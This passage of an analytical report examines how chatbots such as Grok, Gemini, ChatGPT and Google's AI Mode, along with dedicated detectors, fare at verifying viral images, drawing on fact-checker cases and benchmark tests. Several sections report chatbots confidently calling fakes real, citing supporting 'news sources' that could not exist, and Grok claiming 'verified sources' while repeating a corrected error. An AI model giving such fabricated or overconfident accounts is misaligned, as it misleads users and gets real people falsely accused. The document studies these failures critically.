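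Comparison could still help if one answer out of nine mentioned that the picture looked AI-generated, because the summary would list that as a remark only one answer contained. The user would then have to decide whether that answer had noticed something the others missed or was mistaken, and a count of one in nine makes it look like a mistake.

The more basic problem is that people must first decide to check. Adnin and Das found that blind users weigh the context, the stakes, how easily they can verify the output and how believable it is. The Lopez description was believable, hard to verify and apparently unimportant, so there was little reason to check it. Checking selectively is sensible, since checking everything would defeat the purpose of the tools.

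Participants interviewed by Dey and colleagues made a similar distinction, letting AI handle low-stakes tasks but going back to a human for financial or medical information. Dey and colleagues point out that this assumes users can tell in advance which exchanges will matter. The stakes are obvious with a pill bottle but usually not with a picture in a social media feed, where a fake photo of a flood or an arrest comes with the same kind of description as a picture of a woman in the subway.

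Looking at the profile behind the Lopez picture was the check most likely to have worked, because Ide and colleagues list the profile as one of the two places where the post disclosed AI use. One participant in *Misfitting With AI* already does something similar with products, searching online for any unfamiliar brand that Seeing AI reports. Looking up the source works for both blind and sighted users, as long as the account's use of AI is disclosed there.

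## Viral images that people asked Google's AI Mode, Gemini, Copilot and Grok to check

Many people who doubt a picture in the news now ask a chatbot about it instead of looking up its source, which takes some effort. In 2025, journalists documented several cases in which a chatbot was wrong about a viral picture or video.

### A lawmaker in Portugal

In October 2025, many Filipinos wanted to know where Elizaldy Co was. He had recently left the Philippine Congress and had gone abroad shortly before the Senate began investigating corruption in flood-control projects. He denied taking kickbacks, and reports placed him in Madrid, according to Interaksyon's *‘Sana totoo’* (2025). Then a picture appeared that seemed to show him hurrying along a street in Portugal, with one hand out to block the camera.

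VERA Files, a Philippine fact-checker, used a reverse image search to trace the picture to AI Prompt Party, a Facebook group where a member had posted it on 3 October with the prompt used to make it (*FACT CHECK*, 2025). The prompt was to turn an uploaded photo of a man into a "hyper-realistic candid photo" of him avoiding the camera, with noticeable blur and shake. VERA Files ran the prompt in Gemini and got a very similar result. From 6 October, other people posted the picture as real, and posts from three of those accounts drew more than 85,700 reactions and 21,180 shares.

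For *AI's blind spot*, a report by the news agency AFP, Eugenio, Romero and Chopra (2025) tracked down the picture's creator, a middle-aged web developer who had made it "for fun" with Nano Banana, Gemini's image generator. The picture got over a million views across social media. When he saw how many people were sharing it, he added "AI generated" to his own post, but this didn't change the copies.

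People looking for Co had asked Google's AI Mode, the chatbot version of Google Search, whether the picture was real. AI Mode answered that it was authentic, although another Google product had made it. Google did not respond to AFP's request for comment.

Eugenio and colleagues don't give the question's wording or AI Mode's reasoning, so it is unclear what went wrong. Pixel inspection would have been difficult, because the blur specified in the prompt hides small flaws, and any that remain could be attributed to it. A web search was more likely to work, since the original post was online three days before the false ones and VERA Files found it by searching with the picture. Google's tools also embed the SynthID watermark in what they generate, so either AI Mode didn't check for it or the copy people uploaded had lost it.

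### A torch march in Kashmir

A similar failure happened during the deadly protests in Pakistan-administered Kashmir that autumn. Social media users shared a picture of men marching with flags and torches, which AFP's analysis found was made with Gemini. Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot both described it as a genuine image of the protest, according to Eugenio and colleagues.

The Pakistani outlet Soch Fact Check examined what appears to be the same picture, and its flaws were much easier to see than those in the picture of Co. Flames came straight out of motorcyclists' hands, and a child's hand merged with the fire. The picture also had a diamond like Gemini's logo in the bottom right corner. If the chatbots received that version, they missed things that a careful person could see. But AFP doesn't mention whether its copy had the diamond, which is easy to crop out.

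Web search can't have helped much, because there were few genuine photographs or reports to compare the picture with. It began circulating on 28 September, the day the government reportedly cut off internet and mobile phone services in the region. The authorities also warned local media against covering the demonstrations. People are most likely to ask a chatbot about a picture when other sources are this scarce.

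Soch Fact Check's tests with dedicated detection tools were also inconclusive. One tool gave a 99.99% probability that the picture was AI-generated, while another gave 20.64%.

### Why Gemini doesn't recognise its own pictures

Gemini could make a picture and then call it a genuine photograph because a model keeps no memory of the pictures it makes. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers set during training, and generating a picture doesn't change them.

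The request and the finished picture stay in the conversation that produced them, where the model can refer back to them. Someone who finds the picture on Facebook and uploads it starts a new conversation. There, the model receives the picture and that person's request, but no list of the pictures it has made.

A model may also use separate parts to make pictures and to read them. *SelfThinker* (2026) gives the example of Janus, which does both but uses a different visual encoder for each.

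OpenAI warns that ChatGPT can't reliably tell whether it wrote a given text either, and may make up an answer. An earlier version of OpenAI's help page, *Can I ask ChatGPT if it wrote something?*, called such answers "random".

Even if a model has no memory of making an image, it might still recognise traits typical of its own generator. Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026), in *Beyond Generation*, cite earlier work in which models were better at spotting fakes from their own architecture. They also tested whether Google's watermark helps Gemini, by comparing its accuracy on Gemini-made faces with and without SynthID. Accuracy was 10% lower on the watermarked faces, perhaps because embedding the watermark removes some visible flaws. The main experiments used only 50 images per generator, and if these groups were as small, the drop could easily be chance, but the result gives no sign that Gemini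 was reading the watermark from the pixels.

To reliably recognize what its company's tools have made, an assistant therefore needs something outside the model, such as a record of all their output or a detector that reads a signal in the file. OpenAI sends users to a separate verification page for this. Google's SynthID detector is now available through Gemini in Pakistan, where Soch Fact Check used it to identify a later Kashmir video as made with Google's tools.

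The two experts AFP quoted gave different explanations. Alon Yamin, the chief executive of Copyleaks, argued that these models learn mainly from language patterns and lack the specialised visual understanding the job requires. Copyleaks sells AI detection, so it stands to gain if people decide they need a specialised tool. Yamin's explanation is too sweeping, because GPT-5.6 Sol, a later general-purpose model, did better than people in their twenties in the portrait test by Kim and colleagues.

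Specialised tools aren't reliably better, either. *REALIS* (2026) compares detectors on the same measure that Xu and colleagues used for encoders, where 0.5 is chance. Off-the-shelf detectors averaged 0.72, falling to 0.54 on distorted copies. General vision-language models averaged 0.73, falling to 0.59. Detectors reached 0.87 on clean copies after the researchers trained them further on the same kind of images as the dataset's, so Yamin is right that specialised training can help. However, a viral picture from a new generator may not resemble the images a detector was trained on.

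Rossine Fallorina of the Sigla Research Center, a nonprofit, argued that the models are built only to mimic and can't judge whether the result is distinguishable from reality. This seems closer to the truth, because making a convincing picture and judging one are different skills. Zhang and Tang (2026) found in *A Model-Internal Protocol for Assessing Multimodal Models as Integrated Systems* that even strong models that do both often struggled to reason about pictures they had just generated. But "can't" is too strong, because some models do well on some tests.

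Neither explanation depends on who made the picture, and that is probably right. Copilot made the same mistake about the torch march as Gemini did. Gemini failed on its own picture, but without a separate check it had no real advantage over any other chatbot.

### Grok and the destroyed airport

Unlike the other chatbots, Grok answers in public. Since March 2025, X users have been able to tag it under a post and ask whether the post is true, and anyone reading the thread can see the reply. Israel and Iran went to war that June.

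*Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a US policy group, covers what Grok posted between 12 and 15 June. DFRLab used a social media monitoring tool to collect about 450,000 of Grok's posts in English, Arabic and Spanish, then used GPT-4.1 to pick out the nearly 130,000 that concerned the conflict. Almost half of these dealt with misinformation and verification.

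DFRLab's sample of 130,000 answers shows how much people were relying on Grok. DFRLab did not mark those answers right or wrong, so its evidence on accuracy comes from a handful of widely shared posts. The most detailed example is an AI-generated video, viewed more than 6.8 million times, of a wrecked airport said to be Ben Gurion in Tel Aviv.

The man who uploaded the video insisted it was real and challenged people to ask Grok. He asked it himself, and Grok contradicted him. Other users then tagged Grok 353 more times, and it replied 312 times. Sometimes it confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. Some replies placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Grok also reported the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video, although the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

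At first, 31% of Grok's replies confirmed that the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport, or 34% counting those that confirmed damage but named another airport. Most replies did not falsely confirm airport damage, but users had no way of knowing whether their own reply was false. If each reply independently had a 31% chance of confirming the Tel Aviv story, there was about a 67% chance (1 − 0.69³) that at least one of three people asking would get a false confirmation, which they could then post as proof.

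Grok's answers improved once a Community Note, a correction that X users write and rate, appeared under the video. The earliest screenshot of the note dates from 2:39 p.m., and Grok started citing it at 2:40. It cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was inauthentic, although some later replies still called the footage real.

So Grok did better after people had done the checking, but that help is usually missing. Of 29,294 posts that users asked Grok to verify in early 2026, only 3.3% carried a displayed note (Wack and Warren, 2026, *Fact-check?*). For AI-generated videos, the median wait for someone to write a first note was 11.3 hours, and it takes longer for X to display one (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026, *The Synthetic Media Shift*).

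Chrysidis and colleagues found that some note writers link to Grok's replies as evidence. A wrong reply could get into a note, which Grok could then cite. They don't report a case of this, and nothing indicates that the airport note relied on Grok.

Another AI-generated video showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv after an alleged Iranian strike. Grok repeatedly judged it to be real, citing coverage from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Iran had struck Israel, as those outlets reported, but the video wasn't footage of it. A chatbot that searches for the event instead of the footage will tend to make this mistake about any fake that fits the news. Search can also pick up the false caption itself. *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a video of a crowd on a beach, apparently in Goa, that went viral with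 the false claim that it showed asylum seekers arriving in Dover. When Full Fact searched a still from it, Google's AI overview placed the crowd on "Dover Beach".

Grok's replies were sometimes consistent. One rumour, which came with no footage to interpret, claimed that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. DFRLab read more than 170 of Grok's replies about it, and all of them stated that Grok couldn't verify the claim.

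These cases can't be turned into an error rate, because fact-checkers hear about a chatbot's answer when it causes trouble, and AFP gives no count of the fakes that the same tools identified correctly. DFRLab's 31% is a proper rate, but it covers only one video. The closest to a general figure comes from Renault and colleagues, whose work Wack and Warren summarise. On 188 posts, Grok's verdict agreed with a professional fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, nearly as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%).

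Most of those questions were probably not about pictures. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 5% of answered queries were about whether an image or video was authentic. But they collected the queries by searching for phrases such as "is this true", which would miss anyone who asked "is this AI?"

The cases also date from 2025, and Grok has changed since, although Full Fact recorded more errors in 2026.

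### Real photographs from Gaza

Grok also gave the wrong place and date for a genuine news photograph. In August 2025, AFP's Omar al-Qattaa photographed Mariam Dawwas, an emaciated nine-year-old, in her mother's arms in Gaza City. Orsini and Mahieddine report in *Grok, is that Gaza?* that when users asked where the picture came from, Grok identified her as Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen in October 2018.

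This is close to a false alarm, except that Grok said the photograph was recycled, not that it was fake. A test of only whether Grok labeled the picture AI-generated would have missed the error, because Grok treated it as a real photograph.

When users objected, Grok replied that it based its answers on "verified sources". It eventually admitted the mistake, then repeated it the next day when others asked. Louis de Diesbach, a technology ethics researcher, told AFP that correcting a chatbot doesn't change its training. The correction stays in one conversation, which is also why Gemini doesn't remember its pictures.

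Because of the error, Aymeric Caron, a French member of parliament who had posted the photograph in good faith, was accused of spreading disinformation. After Grok gave Yemen as the location of another of al-Qattaa's photographs, internet users accused *Libération*, the newspaper that had published it, of manipulation.

The German broadcaster DW's *Fact check* (2025) describes two more cases, in which Grok misidentified Associated Press photographs taken in Gaza in July 2025. Grok said that a photograph of a girl begging for food was taken in Iraq in 2014. It also told a user that pictures of a malnourished boy and his mother, posted by US senator Bernie Sanders, came from Yemen in 2016. People filled the replies to Sanders with Grok's answer. Atkinson (2025), in *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot*, traced wider claims that the boy was in Yemen to that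 answer.

It is uncertain why Grok placed the photo in Iraq, but it may have matched the subject instead of the image. AAP FactCheck's *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* notes that Reuters photographers took pictures of Yazidi girls fleeing in Iraq in 2014. One girl vaguely resembles the girl in Gaza, but none of the pictures AAP found is the same photograph. DW found the Associated Press original with a reverse image search, which looks for the same picture.

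Asking a second chatbot wouldn't necessarily have helped. Le Chat, from the French company Mistral AI, also placed Mariam Dawwas in Yemen, even though Mistral trains it partly on AFP's articles. In Michigan Public's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025), a story by the US broadcaster NPR, reporters asked other chatbots about pictures that supposedly showed the Israel-Iran war. ChatGPT and Gemini correctly answered that one picture came from elsewhere, but attributed it to the wrong military operations. Claude answered that it couldn't tell whether the material was authentic.

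During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted a photograph of National Guard members sleeping on a floor. Some people suspected it was AI-generated and uploaded it to ChatGPT, which wrongly labeled it fake. Hany Farid, a media forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR for the same story that his team authenticated the photograph, but people were already accusing Newsom of sharing a fake. Farid worries that people submit pictures that don't fit the story they want to tell, and that a chatbot's mistake then gives them a reason to dismiss the evidence.

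## Tests with known fakes: NewsGuard's Sora videos and the New York Times comparison

The viral cases couldn't be used to calculate an error rate, but testers who make or collect the fakes beforehand can measure one because they know the correct answer for each.

In January 2026, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested whether chatbots could recognise AI-generated videos. According to *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), NewsGuard's analysts used Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to make 20 videos based on false claims that had already spread online. Sora adds a small logo that moves around the frame, and the analysts used a free online tool to make a second version of each video without it. They uploaded both versions to Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini and asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated", which gave 40 answers per chatbot for each version.

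| Chatbot | Failures without the logo | Failures with the logo |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 38 of 40 (95%) | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 37 of 40 (92.5%) | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 31 of 40 (78%) | 0% |

NewsGuard doesn't name the model versions. The Decoder, a technology news site, presumes they were Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since come out, so the results only show how the chatbots performed in January 2026.

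When the logo was left in place, the chatbots mostly pointed to it as evidence that AI had made the video, as a sighted person would. They also seemed to search more thoroughly for fact-checks of the claim. Chatbots could help blind people by reading out visible watermarks, which those interviewed by Ide and colleagues missed.

But the logo helps only if the chatbot recognizes what it means. NewsGuard asked Grok about a video with the Sora logo, based on the false claim that Pakistan had transferred 10 Chinese-made fighter jets to Iran. Grok answered that it appeared to be a news segment from "Sora News", which doesn't exist. Real news clips often carry a channel's logo, so the mistake is understandable, but it led Grok to treat the best evidence that the video was fake as a sign that it came from a news channel.

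For videos without the logo, some answers cited support that can't have existed. One fake showed an immigration agent arresting a six-year-old. ChatGPT and Gemini said the scene was at the US-Mexico border and that "news sources" confirmed it or were consistent with it. All three chatbots also vouched for a video of a Delta Air Lines employee kicking a passenger off a plane for wearing a "Make America Great Again" hat.

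### What counted as a failure

NewsGuard counted a refusal to answer as a failure because it didn't tell the user that AI had made the video. This is fair for measuring whether chatbots catch fakes, but less so for measuring whether they mislead people, since "I can't tell" gets the same score as "yes, it's real."

Chomnalez and Marchl don't report the number of refusals, but they report how often each chatbot disclosed that it couldn't detect AI-generated content: 2.5% of tests for ChatGPT, 10% for Gemini and 13% for Grok. If these percentages refer to the 40 answers about videos without logos, and every disclosure counted as a failure, removing the disclosures would still leave 36 failures for ChatGPT, 33 for Grok and 27 for Gemini. There may have been other refusals, but false reassurance probably made up most of the failures.

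The scoring is oddest for ChatGPT. Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesman, told NewsGuard that "ChatGPT does not have the ability to determine whether content is AI-generated". If so, the honest answer to both questions was that it couldn't tell, but ChatGPT would have failed every test by giving that answer. NewsGuard also asked why ChatGPT doesn't usually tell users about this limitation, and Felix did not answer.

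NewsGuard's test also included no genuine videos, so it can't show whether Gemini's lower failure rate came from better detection or just a greater tendency to call videos fake. The analysts asked two questions to find out whether mentioning AI explicitly would help, but the published results combine the answers.

The sample is also small. Grok and ChatGPT differ by one answer. If Gemini's 40 answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate would be about 62% to 88%. The true uncertainty is larger because two answers were about each video.

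Finally, the three failure rates come from tests on videos and don't measure how well the chatbots handle photographs. Movement and sound can give a fake away or make it more convincing, and a chatbot may have different tools for video. In one of its disclosures, Gemini said it couldn't run a direct AI-detection scan on video files.

### Google's images and OpenAI's statement

In one small test with still images, NewsGuard gave Gemini five pictures made with Nano Banana Pro, a Google image generator, after removing the visible watermark. Gemini identified all five as AI-generated.

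The reverse happened with the torch march in Kashmir, and the difference is probably due to a separate check for Google's SynthID watermark. Google's Elijah Lawal told NewsGuard that users can check whether Google's AI generated an image with the verification tool in the Gemini app. Asked about the Sora videos, he said Google had so far announced verification only for its own content.

Five pictures are too few to show that the check is reliable, though. A tool that was right only 55% of the time would still get all five right in about one of every 20 such tests.

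NewsGuard didn't run the same test on ChatGPT or Grok because their owners hadn't claimed that the chatbots had that ability. OpenAI has since adopted SynthID and released its own detector. The detector handles only still images and audio, according to the European Broadcasting Union's verification site, EBU Spotlight, so it would not have helped with the Sora videos.

Felix's statement is sound advice to users, but it understates what OpenAI's models can detect from the pixels alone. Salamon and colleagues showed six models a real face beside a synthetic one and asked them to pick out the fake. GPT-5.2, probably the model behind ChatGPT when NewsGuard tested it, was right 82.5% of the time on average, and up to 97.9% of the time against particular generators. Users face a harder task, because someone who finds a suspicious picture online rarely has a genuine one to compare it with.

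OpenAI's models don't seem to be better at detecting pictures made with OpenAI's own tools. In the portrait test by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 80.3% of the faces made with ChatGPT and 93.9% of those made with Google's Imagen 3. People also found the ChatGPT portraits harder to detect, so the difference probably comes from the pictures themselves.

### Dedicated detectors as the alternative

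People who don't trust a chatbot's verdict can use a dedicated detector. In February 2026, The New York Times compared such detectors with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and SuperGrok, the paid version of Grok. Two later tests show separately how such tools handle real photographs and edited ones.

In late April and early May, NewsGuard tested five commercial detectors on 15 real pictures related to the US-Iran war, most of them from news organisations (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026, *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*). NewsGuard also had ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok edit each picture in two ways. The light edit improved the lighting and blurred parts of the background. The heavy edit changed the meaning, for example by adding a missile hitting a ship.

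| Detector | Real pictures flagged as AI (of 15) | Light edits flagged (of 15) | Heavy edits flagged (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Hive | 0 | 4 | 9 or 11 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |

(NewsGuard gives Hive's result for heavy edits both as nine pictures and as 73.33%, which would be eleven.)

Hive and Sightengine never flagged a real picture, but they missed more heavy edits than the other detectors. AI or Not caught every heavy edit with one false alarm, but it also flagged 13 pictures in which AI had only changed the lighting and blurred the background. Whether those 13 flags are mistakes depends on what the user wants to know. AI did alter the pictures, but the events in them were real, and someone who reads "AI-generated" will probably think they were fake.

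Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a real video of himself in a café to counter rumours that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed him. Hive gave a 96.9% probability that the video was AI-generated, apparently because a filter or light edit had blurred the background. Social media users presented the result as proof that he was dead.

Trying several detectors wouldn't have settled many cases, because at least one of the five disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 pictures. The audit included no wholly synthetic pictures and no chatbots, so it can't show which kind of tool is better overall.

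### Six hundred fakes from the news

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of tool on the same pictures in *WildAIGC-Bench*. They collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, mostly found through fact-checking sites and news reports, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Human reviewers included a fake only if there was specific evidence that the picture was fake, such as the creator's disclosure or the original photograph. The benchmark excludes recycled images.

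Yu and colleagues gave eight general models one picture at a time, with no links or background information, and asked whether it was a real photograph or contained AI-generated content. They counted AI editing and enhancement as fake. The models had to answer "real" or "fake" and give a short reason. They also told the models not to treat a lack of obvious flaws as proof of authenticity, which is more guidance than most users would give.

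The results below are for pictures that Yu and colleagues had cropped, where necessary, to remove the surrounding post.

| Model | Fakes caught | Real photographs called fake |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 61.5% | 16.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.3% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.5% | 12.4% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 46.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.5% | 1.7% |
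| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 37.2% | 1.9% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google released in September 2026, did best when fakes and real photographs counted equally, but it missed 240 of the 600 fakes.

The dedicated tools caught fewer fakes than the general models and raised more false alarms. On average, the general models caught 51.9% of the fakes and called 5.6% of the real photographs fake. Ten detectors that analyse only the image caught 27.6% of the fakes, with a false alarm rate of 11.6%. Six language models trained specifically to find forgeries caught 38.7%, with a false alarm rate of 17.8%.

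These were research detectors, so the result doesn't apply to commercial products such as Hive. But it is a good reason to distrust the advertised accuracy of detectors. One of the ten, which Yu and colleagues had trained themselves, averaged 95% on eight earlier test collections but 60.6% on this one. *REALIS* found a similar weakness when the researchers distorted the pictures. Even its specially trained detectors' scores fell from 0.87 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance.

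GPT-5.6 Sol also did far worse than it had in the portrait test, catching only 40.5% of the fakes collected by Yu and colleagues, compared with about 87% of the fake portraits. It accepted about 98% of the real photographs in both tests.

Several things could explain this. The fake portraits were all wholly synthetic, and each showed one face. Yu and colleagues, unlike Kim and colleagues, gave no labelled examples. They also turned off GPT-5.6 Sol's step-by-step reasoning, while Gemini and Kimi used a low setting. More reasoning might therefore narrow the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the leaders. It probably wouldn't close the gap with the portrait test, because the maximum reasoning setting raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score only from 92.8% to 94.3% in a pilot by Kim and colleagues.

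The age of the fakes also affects detection rates. Chrysidis and colleagues tested Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5-mini, Gemma 3 27B and three dedicated detectors on 10,866 AI-generated images that had drawn Community Notes on X between 2023 and 2025, and on a similar number of authentic images. All the tools caught a smaller share of the newer fakes, while their false-alarm rates stayed fairly steady. Tests on last year's images will therefore tend to overstate how well a tool detects current fakes.

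The collection by Yu and colleagues is also biased, because it contains only fakes that somebody had exposed, and 131 of the 600 come from a single fact-checking site, Lead Stories. Some models' training data may have included these pictures or articles debunking them. A convincing fake that nobody has investigated could be harder to detect. The real photographs come largely from news organisations, with 378 of the 638 from the Australian and American broadcasters called ABC, so the low false-alarm rates may not hold for a blurry phone photo that people have forwarded many times.

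### Edited photographs

Yu and colleagues don't publish separate totals for synthetic and edited images, but they found the original photograph for 20 edited pictures. A model got a pair right only if it called the edit fake and the original real. Tossing a coin for each picture would get about five pairs right.

Gemini 3.8 Flash got eight of the 20 pairs right, Kimi K3 seven and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash six. The other five models did worse than random guessing because they tended to accept both pictures as real, and GPT-5.6 Sol got only one pair right. The ranking is rough with only 20 pairs, but the overall weakness is clear, since most of the 24 tools accepted both pictures in 17 of them.

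A photograph of a shopfront in China shows the reason most clearly. Two parked vehicles were creating a fire hazard. According to Dazhong News, a local news outlet, somebody submitted an edited version with the vehicles removed as evidence that the hazard was gone. None of the 24 tools got this pair of images right. The edited picture shows an ordinary shopfront, which would look suspicious only to someone who had seen the original.

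Additions can be just as hard to spot. Someone added luxury-brand clothes and logos to a press photograph of Australian ministers, and 22 of the 24 tools accepted the result as real. Another photograph showed a Mumbai flyover with an added bus that seemed to be stuck, and 20 tools accepted it as real.

The hardest example was an AI enhancement of low-resolution footage, which looked sharper but contained facial features and clothing details that were not in the recording. Only one of the 24 tools called it fake. People who use such a picture to identify someone could easily accuse the wrong person, and a description of the face would repeat the invented features.

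*LLMs Are Not Yet Ready for Deepfake Image Detection* (2025) describes similar errors by older models. Grok called a picture with a visibly distorted face real because the rest of the scene looked authentic. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, consistently accepted synthetic pictures in a vintage style as real.

### What the surrounding post adds

The Sora test showed how much a visible logo can help, and Yu and colleagues found the same with still images. For 126 of the fakes, they had both the full post or collage and a version cropped to the picture. The general models caught 12.8 percentage points fewer fakes, on average, after cropping. How much they lost depended on what the crop removed:

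| What cropping removed | Number of images | Change in the share of fakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| An AI logo, label or tag | 25 | −23.0 points |
| Text describing the claim | 44 | −10.8 points |
| Both | 12 | −44.8 points |
| Neither | 35 | +1.1 points |

(In the other ten cases, it was unclear what the crop had removed.)

GPT-5.6 Sol depended on these clues the most. It caught 61.9% of the 126 fakes when given the full version and 34.1% when given only the picture. Detectors that look for traces in the pixels improved slightly with cropping, presumably because it removed irrelevant material.

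Text can help because it gives the model a claim to check. One Instagram post had two pictures of cricketers celebrating and a caption placing them at the 2026 final. GPT-5.6 Sol questioned whether the players had been together at that match and called the post fake. Without the caption, it accepted the pictures as real, citing the lighting and the way the players interacted.

This matters for Be My AI, which apparently receives only the equivalent of the cropped version when a user shares a picture from Facebook. A screenshot of the whole post might be better to send because it would keep the caption and any visible label, but nobody has tested this with the app.

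Captions also misled the models in some cases. When cropping removed only the text, the models lost 59 correct verdicts but gained 21. Yu and colleagues tested only one version of each genuine photograph, so their results can't show whether surrounding text also makes models more likely to call real pictures fake.

Even without a caption, a model can sometimes use general knowledge to spot a fake. Given a fake picture of a flooded Disney World, Gemini noticed that the layout didn't match the real park. Kimi rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted both pictures because the light and the terrain or buildings looked coherent. General knowledge helps with famous places, but models have much less of it about ordinary streets. It also can't help with an event after the model's training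 unless the model searches the web.

### How much to trust "real" and "fake"

The figures from Yu and colleagues can be turned into something more useful to a person with a suspicious picture: the chance that a given verdict is wrong. This depends on how many of the pictures people ask about are fake to begin with. Let f be that share, c the share of fakes the model catches, and a its false-alarm rate. The proportion of "real" verdicts that are wrong is then

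f(1 − c) / [f(1 − c) + (1 − f)(1 − a)].

Suppose people submit 1,000 pictures and half are fake. At its measured rates, Gemini 3.8 Flash would label 300 of the fakes and about 8 of the real pictures "fake", so about 97% of its "fake" verdicts would be right. But it would label the other 200 fakes "real", along with 492 real pictures, so 29% of its "real" verdicts would be wrong. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 38% of "real" verdicts would be wrong.

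If one picture in ten were fake, Gemini's "real" verdicts would be wrong only 4% of the time, mostly because few of the pictures would be fake. Its "fake" verdicts would be right 81% of the time.

An answer of "fake" from either of these two models is a fairly strong reason for suspicion, but an answer of "real" should reassure people only a little. "Fake" is weaker evidence when it comes from some other models. MiniMax-M3 called one in six real photographs fake, and Claude Fable 5 called more than a fifth of the real portraits fake in the test by Kim and colleagues.

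The reasons a chatbot gives for its answer don't help much in deciding whether to believe it. Kim and colleagues examined 3,738 short explanations that 19 models gave for their answers. Almost half mentioned that the face looked too smooth. Answers that mentioned smoothness were right 24.4 percentage points more often than usual when the portrait was AI-generated, but 77.6 points less often when it was a real photograph. The models mentioned smooth skin when they had judged a picture to be AI-generated, whether or not it was.

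The Sora test may show the same thing. When the logo was visible, the chatbots also cited distortions and unnatural lighting. Most of those flaws must have remained after NewsGuard removed the logo, but the chatbots then usually failed to identify the video as AI-generated.

None of the 3,738 explanations expressed uncertainty or mentioned a guess, whereas about half of the participants in the earlier human study said they relied on intuition. The numerical confidence ratings that Kim and colleagues requested were more informative, at least for the newest models. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its actual accuracy, and it was 8.5 points more confident when right than when wrong. This improves on the GPT-5.1 models tested by Tan and colleagues, which were less accurate when they were more confident. But an 8.5-point difference is too small for users to identify which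 individual answers are wrong, and people who just ask "is this real?" may not get a confidence rating.

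## The Tow Center test: real news photographs called AI-generated

An experiment from the summer of 2025 used only real photographs, unlike NewsGuard's Sora test, which contained no genuine material and in which chatbots failed on 78% to 95% of unmarked fakes. Aisvarya Chandrasekar and Klaudia Jaźwińska of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism describe the experiment in *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025).

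Tow Center researchers chose ten widely published pictures by photojournalists from prominent agencies, all showing the kind of event that attracts misinformation. They asked seven models whether each picture was real, where and when it was taken, and what its source was. The models were ChatGPT's o4-mini-high and GPT-5 Thinking, Perplexity (a chatbot built around web search), Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot.

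An answer counted as a success if it got the location, the date and the photographer right. Only 14 of the 280 queries (5%) produced such an answer. A human fact-checker could have found all three fairly quickly by following the links from a reverse image search.

The article doesn't break down the 280 queries. Seven models and ten photographs make 70 pairs, so each pair got four queries on average. These may have been four separate questions (real or not, place, date, source). If so, no single reply had to give the place, date and source together, and 14 complete identifications out of 70 would be 20%, not 5%. But Chandrasekar and Jaźwińska write of single answers that met the standard, so it seems more likely that each model got the full set of questions under several conditions. They mention varying the type of upload (a downloaded file or a screenshot) and whether a slower "Deep Research"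 mode was on.

If each model got 40 queries, GPT-5 gave most of the correct answers. It was right "just over a quarter of the time", which would be about 11 of 40. That leaves about three correct answers in 240 attempts for the other six models together.

The standard was also stricter than most users need. Someone checking whether a flood photo is from this morning needs the date and the place, but not the photographer's name. The models did best on location, worse on the date and worst on the photographer, so the 5% understates how often they gave useful information, though users may not have been able to tell which parts were right.

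### Searching for a description instead of the picture

A reverse image search engine, such as TinEye or Google's, turns a picture's colours, shapes, textures and patterns into a digital fingerprint and looks for matches in its database. It doesn't need to identify what the picture shows. If a newspaper has published the photograph, the search can return the article, often with the photographer's credit.

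Most of the chatbots instead seemed to send the search engine only text. They described the picture in words, turned the description into search queries, read the results and refined the queries until they reached an answer.

Users could easily have assumed that ChatGPT searched for the picture itself, because OpenAI's changelog, according to Search Engine Land, announced that from 13 June 2025 it could search the web based on an uploaded image. That wording also fits a system that searches for a description of the picture. GPT-5 sometimes returned addresses of pages that contained the photograph, so it did seem to run a real reverse image search in some cases, though not consistently. Chandrasekar and Jaźwińska think this partly explains its better score.

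They inferred all this from the chatbots' displayed reasoning and search terms, which are not always an accurate record of how they reached their answers. But the mistakes fit the explanation well.

One of the ten pictures was Alberto Saiz's photograph for the Associated Press of people walking through flooded streets in Valencia, Spain, on 30 October 2024. Perplexity's Pro Search mode detected a number plate with the blue European Union band on a car in a pile-up, stucco walls with stone or brick trim, and muddy brown water. It used these details to identify the Valencia floods and the right date. It then searched for photographers who might have covered the floods and picked the correct one. This was the only photograph of the ten that it got right.

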